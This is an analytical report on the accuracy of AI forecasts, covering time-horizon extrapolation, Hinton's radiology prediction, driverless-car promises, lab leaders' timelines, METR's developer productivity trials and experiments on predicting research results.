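Trends also break, as the one in Go did when AlphaGo appeared. Kwa and colleagues warned that automated AI research could speed up their trend and that limits on computing power could slow it. But the possibility of a break favors another forecasting method only if that method can predict the break. Rémi Coulom, who built Go programs, predicted the same date for Go as someone extrapolating the trend would have, and in the 2022 tournament simple extrapolation beat most individual forecasters. Time horizons recently began growing faster than the old trend,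 so people who extrapolated from it expected too little progress.

The most serious objection is that METR-style time horizons may overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models, the estimated horizon at 80% success was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

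METR's method accounts for part of this gap. METR bases its human times on people new to the project, and on its own software these people took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Naam also had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of AI ability. A constant gap would delay the date when AI can do a given job but wouldn't change how fast the horizons grow. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months.

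But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't show whether the difference will persist. If it does, someone could forecast METR's next measurement correctly and still be years too early in predicting when AI can do a programmer's job.

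## Lab leaders, radiology and driverless cars: forecasts that came too early

Forecasters of every kind underestimated how fast AI's scores would rise on tests such as MATH and FrontierMath. But some of the people closest to the technology have also overestimated how fast it would progress, as the founders of AI did in 1957. These overestimates were usually about what AI would do to a job or an industry.

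### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

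The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton was on stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and that neither objected. In a video of the talk, Sutton nods in agreement, according to The Decoder. Gans found the argument compelling too. Gans now says that Hinton's forecast that AI would take over diagnosis was within his expertise, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside it.

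AI caught up with radiologists on narrow tests almost at once. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most detect one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

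Hinton's advice turned out worse than his forecast. The number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have finished around 2022, during a shortage of radiologists.

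Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all the reading, each radiologist could have handled about 56% more cases (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56), so hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that. Demand has grown that much before. When American hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists got faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so AI could replace far more of their work.

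Rules and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

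Hospitals have also adopted software before it worked well. US regulators approved an early program for spotting breast cancer in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010 doctors were using such programs on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Payment rules can evidently speed up adoption as well as hold it back, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of these rules.

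In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The New Republic reports that he has given AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. His clarification makes the forecast more reasonable, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which a country should follow only if it won't need them. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That growth tests the advice, but it is weak evidence of how well AI reads scans.

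### What car executives promised

Rodney Brooks has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. He counts a car as self-driving only if no person helps it, even remotely, which he says is what the term meant when the predictions were made. A more lenient judge might count a few of the predictions as correct.

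Tesla missed even short deadlines. It started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November he talked about doubling it, to about 60. He had also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them.

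Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised. It ended the year with service in five cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and planned to add five more in 2026. Brooks expected it to succeed, according to his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. But in May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars caused hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco. Its only American competitor running cars without a human driver or monitor on board is Amazon's Zoox, which covers much smaller areas of San Francisco and Las Vegas.

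Waymo's cars still need human help. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections. The driverless car companies don't publish how often their cars need remote help, though Brooks says people believe it is every few miles.

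### Brooks's own forecasts

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions, and he has graded them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Brooks's 2018 prediction | No earlier than | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 | Service in San Francisco by 2023, with remote help |
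| The same in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo in five at the end of 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Similar service from Waymo in San Francisco in 2024, with remote help |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | 2027 | No known plans, except perhaps in Singapore |

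Brooks was much closer than the executives on most of these, but he underestimated how quickly Waymo would progress. By his own account, its San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032, and it arrived eight years early. He doesn't count this as a clear miss, because the cars have remote helpers and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. In 2026, however, he decided to count services with remote helpers towards his 50-city prediction. By that standard, his 2032 prediction would have failed.

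The form of Brooks's predictions also favors him. "No earlier than 2028" comes true if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. A forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every technology would have a nearly perfect record so far, but wouldn't help a city plan its roads. Brooks also gave a few latest dates, which are riskier. He predicted that some major city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong.

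Brooks's grade for one of his AI predictions is also generous. He predicted that people would agree on a next big thing "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027, and he counts this as correct because large language models took off in 2023. But those models are a form of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and Brooks describes them that way in the same scorecard. He admits that he had no idea language models would be the breakthrough.

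### Amodei's code and Altman's agents

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) would join the workforce in 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger marks both forecasts as missed, along with Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five of the site's 11 predictions have a final grade, and of those only Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how well AI leaders forecast in general. Todd, by contrast, judges company leaders only a little too optimistic.

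The two verdicts differ partly because they apply different standards. A forecast about "code" could cover all code worldwide or only the code at companies that use AI heavily. Agents could join the workforce at a few technology firms long before most workers encounter one.

Evidence that the forecasts came true is most likely to be found at Anthropic. Sholto Douglas, one of its technical leaders, said in a 2026 podcast that he had been writing code line by line 18 months earlier, but that models could now do one or two days' work alone, like a junior member of the team. Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, appeared in early October, so Douglas was still writing code by hand in roughly the months when Amodei made his forecast.

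By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) also found that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Agents had clearly joined the workforce there, no more than eight months after Altman's deadline. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, because one employee can run several agents at once and then has to check their work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

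### Does "six months" mean six to eighteen?

Todd suggests that when lab leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months, or one to three times the stated wait.

Demis Hassabis's forecast about a Millennium Prize problem fits this rule, since the solution took 20 months instead of 12 to 18. Altman's fits if one company is enough, since he allowed 12 months from January 2025 and agents were doing a large share of Anthropic's work within 20. Amodei's is harder to judge. Under the rule, the latest date for it was September 2026, and in August agents accounted for about 86% of the hours at Anthropic. But that figure measures hours rather than lines of code, and it excludes most of the world's programmers.

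The rule fails for driverless cars. Tripling the executives' predicted waits would have moved some of their dates to the early 2020s, but by Brooks's standard none of the predictions had come true by 2026. The rule also fails for Musk's plan to have 500 taxis in Austin within about three months, since in mid-2026 Tesla still had people riding along in its taxis or following them.

Todd also worked out the rule after seeing 18 months of unusually fast progress. A range whose upper end is three times its lower end is easy to hit, and three forecasts are a small sample. The rule is a reasonable discount for an AI company's forecasts of what its models will soon be able to do, but there is much less reason to apply it to forecasts about whole industries.

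### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the American public mostly the same questions about AI's future (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The 1,334 employees came from every department, so the survey measures what people inside a leading AI company expect, not only practitioners.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
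|---|---:|---:|
| Say AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| Say AI already cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only members of the public who have jobs, and the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

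Nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet. The first row gives the share of people who said yes, not a probability. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that only the public, not the staff, could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those responses from the percentages.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The groups disagreed mainly about how much better AI will get and how much time it saves.

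The researchers put each person's answers into a model of the US economy to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. The largest contributor to this gap was disagreement about how much time AI saves.

Public opinion may be moving towards the staff's view. When the survey company repeated the questions with 7,613 people in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes solution earlier that month, but the survey can't show whether that caused the rise.

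### Why people close to the technology were early

Hinton's mistake came mostly from confusing what AI can do with how fast people adopt it. He predicted fewer radiologists because image recognition was improving, without considering the rest of the job, the demand for scans, or who is liable when a machine misses a tumor. Gans and his co-authors did better in their book *Prediction Machines*, because they looked up what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term. Brooks makes a similar point about technology in general. He thinks many people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

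Slow adoption explains less of the error in forecasts about driverless cars. Customers were willing to ride in them, and cities such as San Francisco let them operate, but the cars could not do everything the executives had promised, and they still need remote staff. The executives overestimated the technology, which is a more serious mistake than misjudging adoption for people who were paying to build it.

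Leaders of AI companies also see unreleased models, which may be why their recent forecasts were off by months rather than decades. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their strongest internal models are safe to release. If companies withhold such models, their leaders will correctly forecast what AI can do but expect others to be able to use it sooner than they can.

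The same problem arises when leaders generalize from their own offices. According to DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), Anthropic's chief economist puts the company about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. DoNews used an AI model to write the item, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is roughly right, a leader who assumes that work elsewhere already resembles work at Anthropic is about 18 months early.

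Anthropic's leaders also have a strong financial reason to name early dates. Huxiu reports that the company earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, and had signed at least $518 billion in long-term commitments, largely for computing. Those commitments make sense only if AI soon becomes far more valuable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion by November 2026. Its leaders' forecasts therefore now also affect its share price.

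Employees across the company gave similarly bold answers in an internal survey, which is some evidence that the leaders believe what they say. The survey doesn't show that access to better models convinced them. Nolan describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and people who choose to work there probably expected very capable AI before they joined.

Commercial pressure alone doesn't predict whose forecasts will come too early. Waymo also had investors to impress, having raised $5.6 billion to pay for its expansion, but it promised to open in two new cities in 2025 and did.

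## Can practitioners predict the results of their own work?

Leaders of AI companies make forecasts about whole industries, often years ahead and with investors listening. Two kinds of experiment avoid most of these complications. In one, programmers predict how long their next task will take with and without AI. In the other, researchers predict which of two machine learning ideas will score higher. The outcomes are fairly clear and are either known within hours or already exist, and the forecasts don't affect any company's share price.

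### The 2025 developer trial

In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR chose them for their programming skill, not for experience building machine learning systems, so their forecasts test judgment about using AI.

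Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The jobs took two hours on average. For nearly all of them, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. Of the groups in the trial, the machine learning experts, who worked at frontier labs and leading universities, come closest to what this report means by practitioners.

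The table shows the forecasts and the result for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---:|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, although they, the machine learning experts and the economists had all predicted it would make them faster. The machine learning experts did no better than the economists, although both groups had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The developers came closest but were still off by 43 minutes.

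The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After weeks of practice, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel quicker than it was.

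The correlation between the developers' forecasts of how long jobs would take and the actual times was about 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The developers could tell long jobs from short ones but were wrong about how AI would affect the time either took. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, because programmers learn how long each job took but not how long it would have taken had they made the opposite choice about using AI.

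The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI.

The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most. That might partly explain the errors of the economists and machine learning experts, who may have had more typical work in mind, but not those of the developers, who were forecasting the same tasks that METR timed.

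### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The results cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speedup by itself.

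The true speedup was probably larger. More developers now refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR considers the data an unreliable measure of the current effect, but thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

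*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. The overall speedup in METR's data was about 6%, and the corrected figure is about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. So the developers' original forecast of 24%, though badly wrong for the tools they had in early 2025, may not have been far off for those released later that year.

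Programmers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, whose median answer was that AI let them do tasks three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an elaborate chart that adds little to a project.

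There are good reasons to discount these answers. Respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025. METR's first trial was finding a slowdown at that time, though it studied different people and used a different measure. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made its staff more accurate, but it may have made them too sceptical.

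In November 2026 METR tried a design that stops people from choosing their tasks. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the difference between the two models, not the full effect of using AI.

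METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, which also suggests that AI now helps its builders. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times as fast when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 2025 trial tested tools that are now well over a year old, so it doesn't prove that AI slows programmers down today. It is still good evidence about forecasting, because the people who made those predictions were wrong about the tools they were using at the time.

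### Choosing between two research ideas

Predicting which idea will work is closer to machine learning researchers' daily work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The task was to predict which idea had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

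Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, took part, with five assigned to each of five topics. They had written 19 papers each on average, and about two thirds had published on their assigned topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs given to people, or 64.4%. It reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the 45 were probably harder than most. Leading models of the time without this training did about as well as guessing. Mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work often misled the human researchers, but not the trained model.

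Forty-five pairs are too few to show that researchers have no skill. A group whose majority vote is right 60% of the time in the long run would still get 22 or fewer out of 45 about one time in eleven. The experts also had only short summaries, and nine minutes is much less time than most people spend thinking about a project that may take them months.

Wen and colleagues also report a higher accuracy, 60%, when they count only the best researcher on each topic. But they picked the best researchers after seeing whose predictions were right. If five people flip coins on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average, so 60% for the best of five is no evidence of skill.

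More recent studies suggest that such results can partly be predicted, even if people find it difficult. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results do at least as well as frontier models. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to working machine learning programs, tested them all, and asked five models to predict the effects. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half the variation in the results. This was probably an easier test than choosing between two published ideas, because half the changes were meant to make the program worse.

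Bansal and colleagues also found that all five models predicted smaller changes than the ones that occurred. Where the score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. An uncertain forecaster should predict smaller changes than the most extreme outcomes, so this gap doesn't show the excessive caution of the forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores. Given how much of the variation Opus 5.5 could explain, predicting about 1.0 would have minimized its errors, so its forecasts were slightly too extreme.

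Neither of these 2026 studies included human forecasters. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested people on choosing experiments rather than predicting their results. They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for eight research problems. The experts decided what to try, and an AI system wrote and ran the code. In the same role, Opus 5.5 matched the best expert on each problem with an estimated less than half the computing time, though the reduction could be anywhere from a factor of 1.15 to a factor of 4.4.

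The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models mostly didn't do this. People who work this way don't need to be good at predicting which idea will succeed, since they can try several and recognise a real gain. This may be why a researcher can have a productive career while doing little better than chance on a test like Wen and colleagues'.

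Jaffe and Sherburn separately asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score each time, so even a perfect forecaster would have some error. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error of a baseline that predicts no change.

### From one experiment to a whole field

The developers and the language researchers were poor at the judgments these tests required. Long horizons, vague questions and the need to impress investors can't explain their errors. However, people who can't predict one experiment may still be able to predict a year of progress in their field.

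Suppose laboratories run 100 experiments in a year, and each has a 20% chance of adding one point to the best score on a benchmark. A practitioner has no idea which will work, and so gives every experiment a 20% chance. As a guide to which experiment to run, this forecast is useless. But it implies a total gain of 20 points, and chance will usually move the total by only about 4 points in either direction:

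√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

The gain will be between 12 and 28 points in about 95% of years. If there were 10,000 experiments worth a hundredth of a point each, the gain would nearly always be between 19 and 21 points. Similarly, the researchers surveyed in 2016 judged the overall pace about right but not the order of the tasks.

As with the researcher surveys, averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the practitioner believes that each experiment has a 30% chance, the forecast will be 30 points instead of 20, and running more experiments won't make it more accurate. The forecasts in METR's first trial had this problem, because the 54 machine learning experts strongly tended to expect AI to save time.

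Averaging also fails when one result matters more than all the others, as with Minerva's jump on MATH. If a single project with a 10% chance of raising the score by 50 points is added to the same 100 experiments, the expected gain becomes 25 points, but the actual gain will be around 20 in nine years out of ten and around 70 in the other.

A practitioner can be right about their own project and still be too pessimistic about the field. Suppose 20 teams each try a different way of solving the same problem, and each has a 10% chance of success. Every team should expect to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A researcher who judges the field by their own prospects will expect the problem to stay unsolved. The 88% assumes the teams would fail for unrelated reasons. If all 20 need the same missing piece, such as data that nobody has collected, the chance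 could be as low as 10%. Someone who has tried to build the system is more likely than an outsider to know that the piece is missing.
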